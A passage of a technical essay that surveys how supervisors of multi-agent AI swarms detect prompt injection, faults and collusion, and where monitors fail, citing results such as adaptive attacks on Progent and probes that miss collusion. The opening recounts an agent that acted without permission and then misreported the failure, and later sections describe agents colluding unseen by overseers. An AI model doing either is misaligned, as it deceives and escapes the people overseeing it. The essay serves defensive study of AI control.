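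That message supports the concern about agents judging their own work. The primary agent reported that the installation had failed because of a missing dependency, and proposed a better way of managing dependencies. It didn't mention that it had lacked permission. It gave a fuller account of the violation only later, when the laboratory head questioned it in a structured debriefing.

One incident cannot establish how often such failures happen or what caused this one. The two agents differed in model, context and role, so it is unclear which difference led the oversight agent to object. The oversight agent had seen the first thread and still advised against the tool, so its separate context does not fully explain the objection. It also had operational duties, including architecture and engineering, so the case does not test the Coalition's condition. Cuadros built the system and took part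 in the events, although the account rests mainly on logs.

This one case is enough to show that a different model, a separate context and access to raw data do not guarantee a complete inspection. The oversight agent checked the installed packages but missed changes to the files and the registry. Comparing the disk before and after the incident would have revealed those changes, whichever model ran the comparison.

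### Where full separation is necessary

The strongest argument for full separation is that any process with a job in the swarm must sometimes treat an agent's message as a request. The process that holds the credential for suspending agents should never have to do that. A looser separation, in which an agent supervises one incident while working on another, is not enough because agents can share memory and channels across incidents. An attacker in the supervised incident could therefore reach the supervisor through its work on the other one.

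The other benefits don't require the supervisor to be free of all operational duties. To avoid a conflict of interest, it only needs to have no responsibility for the success of the work it judges. It could have duties elsewhere, just as an outside accountant has other clients. Seeing the whole swarm requires access to all the records. Reducing shared errors requires a different model or a check that uses no model, and a supervisor with no operational duties may still lack both.

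An operator who wants the savings from SupervisorAgent can run it as one of the watched agents. The operator should then store the original tool results beside the rewritten ones, so the supervisor can see what SupervisorAgent changed.

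## What a deterministic supervisor can and cannot enforce

The Coalition for Secure AI also calls its proposed oversight agent a "Deterministic Supervisor", but does not define "deterministic". It wants the supervisor to act on "malicious intent", which a fixed rule cannot recognise in a message. Whether the supervisor can meet both requirements depends on which part of it has to be deterministic.

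### What "deterministic" means

A decision, such as allow, deny or suspend, is deterministic if the rules in force, the record so far and the current event together determine it. Anyone who later has all three can recompute the decision and get the same answer. The record must therefore include everything that affects the decision. If a rule forbids payments after 6 p.m., the record must include the time on the supervisor's clock.

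A deterministic decision can still be wrong. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) examines rules for deciding whether an automated test has found a real security flaw. One rule gave perfectly repeatable answers, yet in 97% of 1,932 attacked cases, forged evidence led it to confirm a flaw that did not exist. A hardened version was just as repeatable and cut this rate to 0%, but it confirmed only 18% of genuine flaws, while the original confirmed all of them.

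A deterministic decision can also be complex and involve a language model. In *Progent* (2025), a language model writes rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, and revises them as the agent reads new material. An ordinary program then applies the rules to each call. An auditor can reproduce a decision only with the rules in force at the time, so *Ajar* (2026), which compares Progent with three other defences, saves a copy of Progent's rules at every decision point. The other three defences return the same decision on a request at any point in the task.

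A language model acting as judge could in principle be deterministic too, if it always chose its most probable next word, but in practice this setting does not guarantee repeatable results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) used this setting for an agent and ran the same attacks three times. On one group of tasks, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points between runs.

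### The reference monitor

The standard model of a fixed checker comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A legitimate user of such a machine might write a program to read other people's files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

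- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied them to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But programs read from and wrote to devices through the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

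As described, the Coalition's gateway fails the second requirement because it inspects only a "high percentage" of model calls. A gateway that holds the only credentials for the tools could meet it. The size requirement is harder for a language model to meet than for a page of rules about tool calls, which is short enough to check. The Coalition says that proving a model will never obey an injected instruction is considered theoretically impossible, because the possible inputs are endless.

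### What a monitor can enforce by stopping things

Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. "No agent deletes the customer database" is one. When a run breaks a safety property, it does so at some definite step, and nothing that comes later can repair it. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run outside it, then for some i, the first i steps of σ followed by any continuation τ also lie outside Γ:

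σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that someone repairs an outage. A monitor never has grounds to halt a run for violating this property, because the repair could still happen later. Halting the agents would not repair the outage either.

Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If the agents must restore service within an hour, the run has failed if service is still down when the hour ends. A supervisor cannot enforce this deadline because it can halt the agents but cannot stop time from passing. It could enforce a limit of a thousand agent steps by blocking further steps. A supervisor can therefore raise an alarm when a repair is late, but cannot guarantee that the repair arrives on time.

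Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a record of one run does not show that. Schneider concludes that a monitor cannot enforce exactly the rule "no secret leaks". It can enforce a stricter rule that implies this one, such as "no messages after reading the secret", but this also stops harmless messages.

Some monitors can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, state machines that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. An edit automaton can signal to the program that an action has gone through while holding it back, then release it once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

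A monitor that can only halt jobs cannot enforce the rule that any job that acts must eventually write an audit entry, because a job that has not written one may still do so. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back the job's actions until the entry appears and then releasing them all. If the entry never appears, the automaton releases nothing, which also satisfies the rule.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this method works for every infinite renewal property. These are rules under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. They include every safety property and some liveness properties. They don't include the rule that agents must eventually release every resource they take, if there are two or more resources. Agents could keep taking one resource before releasing another, so there might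 never be a moment when everything is free and the monitor can let through the actions it has held.

A supervisor could hold back file changes this way, but not an email the agent needs a reply to, because the recipient cannot reply until it is sent. Inserting actions is also awkward for a supervisor without operational duties. For example, if it inserted a command to restart a server, it would be doing part of the repair. Inserting an audit entry would not cause this conflict.

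### A rule worked through

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an exact way to state the rule that no agent sends data outside once any agent it has heard from has read a confidential file. Its definitions are written for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. Dongol's monitor has an initial state, a decision function and an update function. The decision function takes the current state and a request, and returns "allowed" or "denied" and a new state. The update function changes the state after other events. The state replaces the full history and contains only what the rules need.

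For this rule, the state is a set M of agents that may know something confidential. It starts empty and changes as follows:

- If agent X reads a confidential file, the monitor adds X to M.
- If X sends a message to Y while X is in M, the monitor adds Y to M.
- If X asks to send data outside, the monitor denies the request when X is in M and allows it otherwise.

Schneider's machine for a single program has one state for "no file read" and another for "file read". This one extends it to a group. Writing the rule as a machine also makes clear that the ban covers an agent that reads the file itself, and that a message counts only if its sender was already in M. The English version leaves both points open.

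In the trace below, agent A searches company documents and agent B posts updates on a public status page.

| Event | M afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B asks to post "We are investigating" | empty | Allow |
| 2. A tells B "Starting the search" | empty | None needed |
| 3. A reads a confidential contract | A | None needed |
| 4. B asks to post "Still investigating" | A | Allow |
| 5. A tells B "Found the cause" | A, B | None needed |
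| 6. B asks to post "We have found the cause" | A, B | Deny |

The monitor allows the fourth event because B has received no message from A since A read the contract. It denies the sixth, although the post is harmless, because the machine records that A sent a message but not what the message meant. Agents also never leave M, so in a swarm whose agents message each other often, one confidential file could soon stop every agent from posting. An operator could remove an agent from M after restarting it with an empty memory, provided the files it would read again contained nothing confidential.

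A finer rule can interfere less with ordinary work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies against prompt injection, which arrives through untrusted data. One, from the FIDES system, rejects consequential actions whenever the surrounding context is labeled untrusted. The other, built in the FORGE system, decides by provenance, meaning where data came from. Both setups also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time under the FIDES policy and 0.9% under the FORGE policy, a difference within the margin of error. But agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under the FORGE policy and only 33.2% under the FIDES policy.

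No refinement of the labels would catch a leak through an ordinary file that paraphrases a confidential one. Suppose the confidential contract states that the company's largest customer will leave in June, and a manager has written in an ordinary planning note, "Our biggest client won't be with us this summer." B reads the note and asks to post "We expect spare capacity from July, when a major client moves on." M is empty, so the monitor allows the post. Nothing in the record shows that the note paraphrases the contract. The Coalition describes a broader version, the "semantic mosaic effect", in which an agent infers a secret from documents that each look harmless, and says that no existing system can reliably detect it.

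Checking the text of posts against the contract would fix the unnecessary denial in event 6 and catch direct quotations, but the paraphrase would still pass. The monitor also depends on a complete list of the ways to send data, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep inside a system. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent leaks an account number without sending a message, by requesting a web page whose address contains the number.

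### What proofs and tests show

A rule that ignores meaning can still give a strong guarantee. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys injected text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it can leak only secrets that the reference agent could also leak. An assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass this test, because its task already involves disclosing the calendar.

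Dongol then proves that a monitor can make any plan relatively secure by permanently withdrawing, when the agent first reads untrusted text, every tool that an injected instruction could call. The proof holds whichever texts the model treats as instructions. It assumes that each injected instruction triggers one call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools later is not enough, because if the agent reads an email before locking its sending tool, an injected call can get through in between.

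The theorem does not cover the agents in the 2 a.m. incident. It requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, but the on-call agent chooses each step based on what it finds in the logs. Dongol also leaves multi-agent systems out of scope. The theorem also does not show that the agent remains useful, since a monitor that denies every call makes an agent relatively secure too.

In experiments, the effectiveness of deterministic checks has varied widely. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a deterministic check before execution cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 43.6%. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers reported a fall from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads.

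But that result came from a fixed set of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that many earlier defences, which trained models to resist injected text or tried to detect it, had also looked strong on fixed tests. When other researchers adapted their attacks to twelve such defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Progent's developers did try three adaptive attacks on the language model that updates the rules. They simulated a user who approved every update, and the attack success rate rose only marginally.

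Narisetty and colleagues repeated and extended that test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they ran themselves, using it both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, combined them with all the planted instructions, and ran everything three times. In their own adaptive attack, they described the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it.

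| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments, did not test Progent, because the model ignored the planted instructions even without a defence. Leaving them out raises the means to about 39%, 6% and 4%. The protection also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about fifteen times as many model calls.

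Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack succeeded less often because its gentler wording, meant for the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. The lower success rate therefore does not show that Progent resists adaptive attackers. They call the result "consistent with" fixed rules being harder to defeat than detectors, but say it does not establish this. They tested one defence and one style of attack on a weak model. They did not try text optimised with access to the model's internals, or an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same approach.

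Attacks that use only permitted actions are the most worrying for a swarm, where one agent can pass a stranger's request to another as if it were authorised. Better enforcement of rules about tools and arguments will not stop these attacks.

### Uncertain detection and fixed response

The Coalition's wording suggests a way to reconcile its demands. It asks for "deterministic infrastructure hooks" that contain an agent when the supervisor detects "high-confidence malicious intent". The hooks can be deterministic even if the detection is not. A language model or another detector reads the messages and scores them for malicious intent. The supervisor stores the score as part of the event e, then applies a fixed rule to decide what to do.

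Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a working system built along these lines. The agent cannot run tools itself and can only propose actions to a separate process, which checks them in up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules allow, deny or pass on a request according to the type of action and the file it concerns. They settle most requests.
2. Thirty-seven patterns look for known dangers, such as commands that delete whole directories, while a small trained classifier looks for prompt injection. A matching pattern blocks the action, as does an injection verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85. An injection verdict below 0.85 sends the action to the next stage.
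3. A language model different from the agent's judges the action without seeing the conversation. It handles at most 100 requests a day by default.
4. A person decides what remains unresolved. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, the system denies the request.

An error at any stage also blocks the action. The system labels sensitive data so that it can stop an agent that has read a password file from later sending the contents out in a web request. It records every verdict, with the stage and rule that produced it, in a tamper-evident log.

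Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and tested the checks by feeding them harmful tool calls directly. With default settings, the checks blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks and no legitimate actions, and with the strictest settings they blocked every attack. Fokou designed both the system and the tests, so the figures measure how the system handles the kinds of attack its designer expected. The classifier tends to mistake harmless emails and file contents for attacks, so operators can exempt those actions from it and send them to the language model instead.

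Parallax treats the same doubtful action differently once its language model has judged 100 requests that day. An auditor can therefore reproduce a decision only if the log includes the number of requests the model had already judged.

When a supervisor applies a fixed rule to a recorded score, its decisions can be audited. Suppose a detector gives one of B's messages a score of 0.91 and the rule suspends agents at 0.85. If the message, score, threshold and rule version are on file, an auditor can confirm that the rule required the suspension. The operator can also apply a threshold of 0.95 to last month's scores to see which suspensions would not have happened. Both must use the stored scores, because running the detector again might produce different ones.

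The audit cannot show that B was compromised. A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of an attack only if someone has checked the detector's scores against known cases, so "high confidence" requires a measured error rate as well as a score. If an attacker can write text that scores 0.84, the fixed rule will let it through every time.

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) shows that enforcing a threshold perfectly adds little when the risk score behind it carries little information. A list of permitted tools blocked all 151 attempts to use a tool outside an agent's role. But 46.6% of prompt injections and 57.9% of attempts to poison an agent's memory succeeded, because they requested permitted tools and data. The only remaining sign of attack was the risk score, which exceeded the threshold of 75 for just 2.7% of hostile requests. Part of that score was random, so these percentages do not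 predict real attack rates.

Designers can limit the damage from a wrong score by letting detectors tighten the fixed rules but never loosen them. The adaptive attacks on Progent targeted a model that could add permissions. Narisetty and colleagues did not use a Progent setting that only lets the model narrow them. Fooling a detector that can only tighten the rules may let an attacker do something the fixed rules already allow, but not anything they forbid. A false alarm can still stop an agent from doing useful work.

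## Swarm health: what can be measured and how well

A fixed rule for suspending agents can be no better than the measurements it acts on. The Coalition for Secure AI wants its supervisor to watch the swarm's "semantic health", which concerns what the agents' messages mean. But a swarm can also fail because an agent has stopped, an agent is using far too many resources, or too much depends on a single agent. Swarm health therefore has four components. For each one, the table shows what a supervisor can observe and gives an example, set in the swarm from the 2 a.m. incident, of a fault that leaves the other three looking normal.

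| Component | What a supervisor can observe | A fault in this component alone |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Time since an agent's last signal, steps of work completed | The search agent's process dies while the others wait for its answer |
| Behaviour | Calls made, money spent, permissions used | The on-call agent repeats one harmless log query thousands of times an hour |
| Meaning | What messages claim or request, compared with evidence and policy | The on-call agent blames the wrong code change in an ordinary message |
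| Structure | Whose output reaches whom, and who decides | Three agents confirm the diagnosis, but all three took it from the on-call agent |

In the last example, every message can be true. But the three confirmations the engineer sees reflect only one opinion, and the on-call agent's next mistake may also be confirmed three times.

### Responsiveness

A supervisor can check that an agent is running by listening for heartbeats, short messages that the agent sends at regular intervals. If they stop, the supervisor suspects a crash. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) judges failure detectors by completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed process and keeps suspecting it. Accuracy means that it does not suspect processes that are still running. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since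 a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

If messages can take any length of time to arrive, no time limit lets a supervisor detect every crashed agent without ever suspecting a working one. A supervisor that gives up on a silent agent after 60 seconds will wrongly suspect one whose heartbeat arrives in the 61st, because until then it looks the same as a crashed agent. A ten-minute limit fails in the same way when a message takes eleven minutes, and a supervisor that never gives up never detects a crash. Chandra and Toueg therefore studied detectors that make mistakes and later correct them. They proved that processes can still reach agreement with such a detector if most of the processes keep running and the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one working process.

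*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) applies heartbeats to language-model agents. It proposes a common format in which agents report their state to a status server, which passes each change on to dashboards and other software. The protocol dates from October 2026 and is at version 0.1, and no standards body has endorsed it.

Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat. If nothing arrives for 2.5 intervals, which allows for one lost message and some delay, the server marks the agent as unreachable. It marks an agent with a 10-second interval after 25 seconds of silence and clears the mark as soon as the agent sends anything. The rule catches every crash, because a crashed agent sends nothing, but it also marks a working agent cut off by a 30-second network fault. Such errors are tolerable if the only consequence is that new work goes to other agents,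 but the mark would be a poor reason to revoke an agent's credentials.

Heartbeats can continue after the work has stopped, for example if a separate part of the program sends them. The protocol therefore includes an optional counter that an agent increments whenever it finishes a step, such as a model call. If the counter does not change for too long while a task is in progress, the server marks the agent as stalled. Tasks waiting for approval or for another agent do not trigger the mark, so the server would miss two agents waiting for each other, although an optional time limit on tasks could expose them.

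The format separately records an agent's life-cycle state, its health, the progress of each task, its turn to speak in a shared conversation, and any restrictions on it. Other components can also report on an agent. If its peers' calls keep timing out while it reports that it is healthy, the server shows both reports. An agent cannot lift a quarantine imposed by a guardrail. But Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send correct heartbeats and false reports indefinitely. The protocol also excludes prompts and replies to protect sensitive content, so it carries little information about the meaning of what agents read and write.

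### Behaviour

A gateway can count an agent's calls without relying on the agent's own report. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests limiting how many documents an agent may retrieve per minute and cutting it off automatically when it exceeds the limit. Choosing the limit is hard because an on-call agent reads far more than usual during an outage.

As part of their evaluation of sentinels, Gosmar and Dahl ran three simple behavioural checks on 100 synthetic conversations, half of them hostile. The checks looked for more than eight messages from one sender within ten seconds, repeated probing, and messages of abnormal length. They flagged 40 of the 50 hostile conversations, including every one with a burst of messages or repeated probing. They missed all ten in which the attacker switched between senders, the pattern most specific to a swarm.

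They also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless conversations, exactly those in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. A count can show that an agent keeps asking for the same thing, but finding out why requires looking at the content. Gosmar and Dahl suggest passing the behavioural signal to a language model or to the component that decides on a response, rather than treating it as a verdict.

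### The meaning of messages

For their main test, Gosmar and Dahl used 1,000 messages written by the language model Grok 4.7. Half were attacks: prompt injections, attempts to extract data, false or unsupported statements, misuse of tools, and impersonation. The harmless half was deliberately difficult, and included messages that quoted attacks, discussed security flaws or requested authorised data exports.

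The researchers compared four fixed text patterns with two small language models running on a laptop, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B. Each model gave every message a risk score between 0 and 1 for each kind of attack. The system flagged a message if its injection score reached 0.70 or any other score reached 0.50.

They summarised the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of flagged messages that are attacks, and recall R is the share of attacks that the detector flags:

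F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags. In the table, "combined" means that the system flagged a message if at least one of the patterns, the behavioural checks or the model flagged it.

| Detector | Attacks flagged, of 500 | Harmless messages flagged, of 500 | F1 | Typical delay per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 130 | 50 | 0.38 | Under 0.1 ms |
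| Gemma 4 | 419 | 57 | 0.86 | 9.5 s |
| Gemma 4, combined | 419 | 84 | 0.84 | 9.5 s |
| Qwen3 | 217 | 11 | 0.60 | 5.6 s |
| Qwen3, combined | 276 | 58 | 0.66 | 5.6 s |

Gemma 4 found all 100 attempts to extract data but only 68 of the 100 false or unsupported statements, which it had to judge from its own knowledge. It caught every easy attack and 93 of the 135 hard ones. It was worse at identifying the type of attack, and labelled only 8 of the 50 impersonation attempts correctly. A supervisor that chose its response by type of attack would therefore often choose the wrong one.

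Combining detectors improved results with Qwen3 but worsened them with Gemma 4. The fixed patterns caught no attacks that Gemma 4 had missed and added 27 false alarms. Qwen3 flagged messages less readily, so the patterns and behavioural checks caught 59 attacks it had missed, but they also added 47 false alarms. When the researchers let only the most reliable patterns flag messages on their own, the extra false alarms disappeared, but the system still caught no more attacks than Gemma 4 alone.

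Adjusting the thresholds made a bigger difference. The researchers chose new ones on about half of the messages and tested them on the rest. Qwen3's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Gemma 4's F1 barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89. Qwen3 had detected many of the attacks it appeared to miss, but had scored them below the original threshold. A threshold that suits one model can therefore be badly wrong for another, so an operator who replaces the model behind a supervisor has to recalibrate the thresholds.

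Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 messages and agreed closely with the intended labels. But the corpus is artificial, and almost every conversation in it is a single message. Stronger models would probably do better than the two tested, which are small enough to run on a laptop.

### When attacks are rare

Half of the messages in that test were attacks. In a working swarm the share would be far smaller, so a smaller share of alerts would be real. Suppose agents exchange 10,000 messages, of which 10 are attacks. Gemma 4, with a recall of 0.838 and a false-positive rate of 0.114, would flag about 8 of the attacks and about 1,100 of the 9,990 harmless messages, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. If a person needs two minutes to check each alert, checking them all would take about 38 hours.

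This calculation probably overstates false alarms, because Gosmar and Dahl made their harmless messages hard to classify. But the false-alarm rate would still have to fall a long way, to about one in 1,200 harmless messages, for half of the alerts to be real at the same recall.

A second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it has the same error rates as Gemma 4 and the supervisor acts only when both flag a message. Recall falls to 0.838 × 0.838, or 0.70, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.114 × 0.114, or 0.013. That leaves 7 true alerts and about 130 false ones. The second detector adds little computation because it needs to read only the messages that the first one flagged.

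Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same messages. In the test, the fixed patterns and Gemma 4 both flagged the same 23 of the 500 harmless messages. If their mistakes had been independent, the overlap would have been about 6. A harmless message that quotes an attack contains the phrase that triggers the pattern, and the same phrase can cause the model to flag it too.

| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
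|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 flags the message | 8.4 | 1,139 | 0.7% |
| Gemma 4 and the fixed patterns both flag it | 2.6 | 460 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 and an equally good independent detector both flag it | 7.0 | 130 | 5% |

Requiring the patterns to agree removed most of the false alerts but an even larger share of the true ones, so the remaining alerts were slightly less reliable. When Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma 4 again, it gave each of the 1,000 messages the same score as the first time, so running it twice would have changed nothing.

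A more useful second check would draw on different evidence. If a message looks like an injection, the supervisor can check the gateway's records for whether the receiving agent then called a tool its task did not require. If this check confirmed 90% of the real attacks and only 1% of the false alarms, 7 or 8 true alerts and 11 false ones would remain. A person could review these in well under an hour, but if the supervisor suspended agents automatically, more than half of the suspensions would hit healthy agents.

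### Errors without an attacker

Honest mistakes can also corrupt a swarm, and they contain no suspicious wording. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 25 detection methods find such mistakes. Teams of agents were given tasks built like an escape room, where they had to choose the order of the puzzles, solve mathematical or coding clues, read instruments, call tools and enter the result. The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so a program could label each action as correct or faulty. They ran the tasks with five language models and tested the detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them faulty.

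The methods included statistical detectors, graph-based detectors and language models acting as judges. They relied heavily on labelled examples of faults, which an operator of a new swarm will not have. Their performance also varied with the model running the agents. The hardest errors to detect included those in long chains of reasoning and those that caused further errors.

Checking whether the agents completed the task misses some faulty actions. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of faulty actions occurred in puzzles that the agents solved. These included every error in choosing the next puzzle. Ma and colleagues suggest that such errors harm the longer plan rather than the current puzzle, so the damage appears later and elsewhere. To find its origin, a supervisor has to know which agents received each agent's output.

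### Structure as a graph

The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of agents. Six agents can form 15 pairs, and 50 can form 1,225. Researchers therefore represent a swarm as a graph, with points (nodes) for the agents and lines (edges) for the messages between them.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, use such a graph to follow an attack through several steps. In their version, nodes also stand for tools, and edges also stand for tool calls. A path is a sequence of edges, such as an email passing from one agent to another and then into a tool. The system works as follows:

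1. Before the swarm starts, the system draws every connection that the design allows. A language model proposes likely normal paths and attack paths, and security experts correct the list.
2. While the swarm runs, the system turns each message and tool call into an edge with a time and content.
3. Fixed rules check permissions. One model looks for misbehaviour at each node, and another looks for prompt injection along each edge.
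4. The system compares the growing path with its library of attack paths. If they match, it checks the nodes and edges on that path again with a lower threshold for suspicion.
5. If the path still looks suspicious but every node and edge seems normal, a person decides.

The second look in step 4 uses structure sensibly. A weak sign of injection may not justify an alert by itself, but it deserves more attention when the message is two steps away from a tool that sends email.

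He and colleagues tried the system on an email assistant with one agent that sorts messages, one that summarises them and one that replies. In one attack, an incoming email tricked the sorting agent into passing it to the replying agent, which then sent false information in the user's name. In the other, the replying agent also looked up private details from the user's calendar. The system detected both attacks, but it had to examine the content of the messages and the tool calls as well as the graph, because both attacks followed routes that ordinary emails also take.

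He et al. also tried it on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system, where it traced malicious code hidden in a request for a summary. These demonstrations cover a few attacks that the researchers prepared, and they report no detection rate or false-positive rate.

### Learning which agents look wrong

The library of attack paths contains only what someone has thought of. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, train a detector on examples instead. After each round of conversation, a language-processing program converts what each agent has said into a list of numbers, h, and does the same for the messages on each edge, e. A graph neural network, which is a model that learns from connected data, then updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that sent it messages:

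h_i(new) = COMB( h_i , AGGR_j ψ( h_j , e_ij ) )

Here ψ blends sender j's numbers with the numbers for its messages to agent i, AGGR pools the results over all senders, and COMB merges the pool with agent i's own numbers. After one update, an agent's numbers reflect its direct contacts, and after two they also reflect its contacts' contacts. A final function converts an agent's numbers into a probability that it is under attack. The numbers for an agent that repeats a false claim can therefore differ depending on whether it started the claim or received it.

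Wang and colleagues trained the detector on conversations between agents running on GPT-4o-mini, labeled to show which agents were attackers, and then applied it to groups running on other models. When the attack planted false material in agents' memory, recognition accuracy was above 75% in most cases. Accuracy was above 80% in a framework where agents play different roles. These figures do not measure how many innocent agents the detector would have cut off.

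A detector trained on groups of eight agents also limited the spread of false answers in groups of 20 to 80 by blocking messages from agents it flagged. However, it can identify an attacker only after the attack has begun to spread, and Wang and colleagues note that some agents have already succumbed by then.

Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, do without labelled attacks. Their system compresses the conversation graph, including earlier rounds, into a smaller representation and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Because it learns mostly from normal exchanges, it should rebuild those well and unusual ones badly. The training error combines two parts:

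L = α L_text + (1 − α) L_links

L_text measures how badly the system rebuilds what the agents said, L_links measures how badly it rebuilds who wrote to whom, and α sets the balance between them. The system uses the same two kinds of error to give each agent an anomaly score, and it removes the agent with the highest score before the next round.

In one example, four agents disagreed about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent after the first round and one that had made a mistake after the second, and the remaining two agreed on the correct answer. Across the tests, the detection rate averaged above 80% and peaked at 94.74%.

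GUARDIAN treats being unusual as a sign of being wrong, but when most agents in a group have accepted a false claim, the unusual agent may be the only one that is right. The tests also covered only three to seven agents, all with the same role. On mathematics problems, the group's accuracy with GUARDIAN fell from 55.1% with three agents to 45.5% with seven, while its accuracy with a version that ignored earlier rounds rose from 50.2% to 53.2%. These figures give little reason to expect the method to work on a swarm of fifty, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as scaling robustly.

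A later system, INFA-Guard, separates agents that start an attack from those that others have converted, as *PropGuard* (2026) explains. This affects the response, since a converted agent may need only a correction. According to *CatchBench* (2026), none of the published tests of G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and SentinelAgent centres on agents that keep using outdated information, although this can happen in any long-running swarm.

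### Detecting collusion

Colluding agents coordinate towards a goal that their operator has not approved, and may hide it. One way to detect collusion is to look at its results. *Colosseum* (2026) gives agents a cooperative task and measures whether a subgroup gains an advantage, using regret, the gap between the outcome achieved and the best one available. It also uses a language model to judge the agents' conversations. Both methods showed unprompted collusion across the nineteen models in the study. But measuring regret requires knowing what a good outcome would have been, which is easier in a designed task than during an outage.

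Reading agents' conversations does not reveal collusion if the agents never mention it. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, examined one environment where agents colluded without being instructed to. The agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The researchers therefore used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes.

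A probe gives one score per agent, but the supervisor does not know which agents might be colluding. Rose and colleagues' framework, HELIOS, treats this as a statistical test over subgroups. In the simplest case, it computes

Λ = max over G of p_G(X) / p_0(X)

where X is the set of probe scores, p_G(X) is their probability if subgroup G is colluding, and p_0(X) is their probability if nobody is. A large value of Λ means that some subgroup explains the scores much better than innocence does. Four agents form 11 subgroups of two or more, and twenty form more than a million, so chance has many more opportunities to produce a suspicious one. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every size of subgroup and strength of signal, and none of theirs won on every task.

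The probes were trained on committee discussions and then tested on blackjack games in which players secretly signalled their card counts. On each of four models, the best method scored an area under the curve of 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet, given the game transcripts and examples from the committee discussions, caught 11 of 20 collusive games. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to.

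Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a likely reason. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The probe from Rose and colleagues' benchmark separated colluders from refusers with a score of 0.46, no better than chance. Another detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

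Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe on examples that included agents that had refused the hostile instruction. It scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. A supervisor using these probes could still learn that a hostile instruction had reached an agent, but it should not suspend agents on that basis, because it would also suspend those that had refused.

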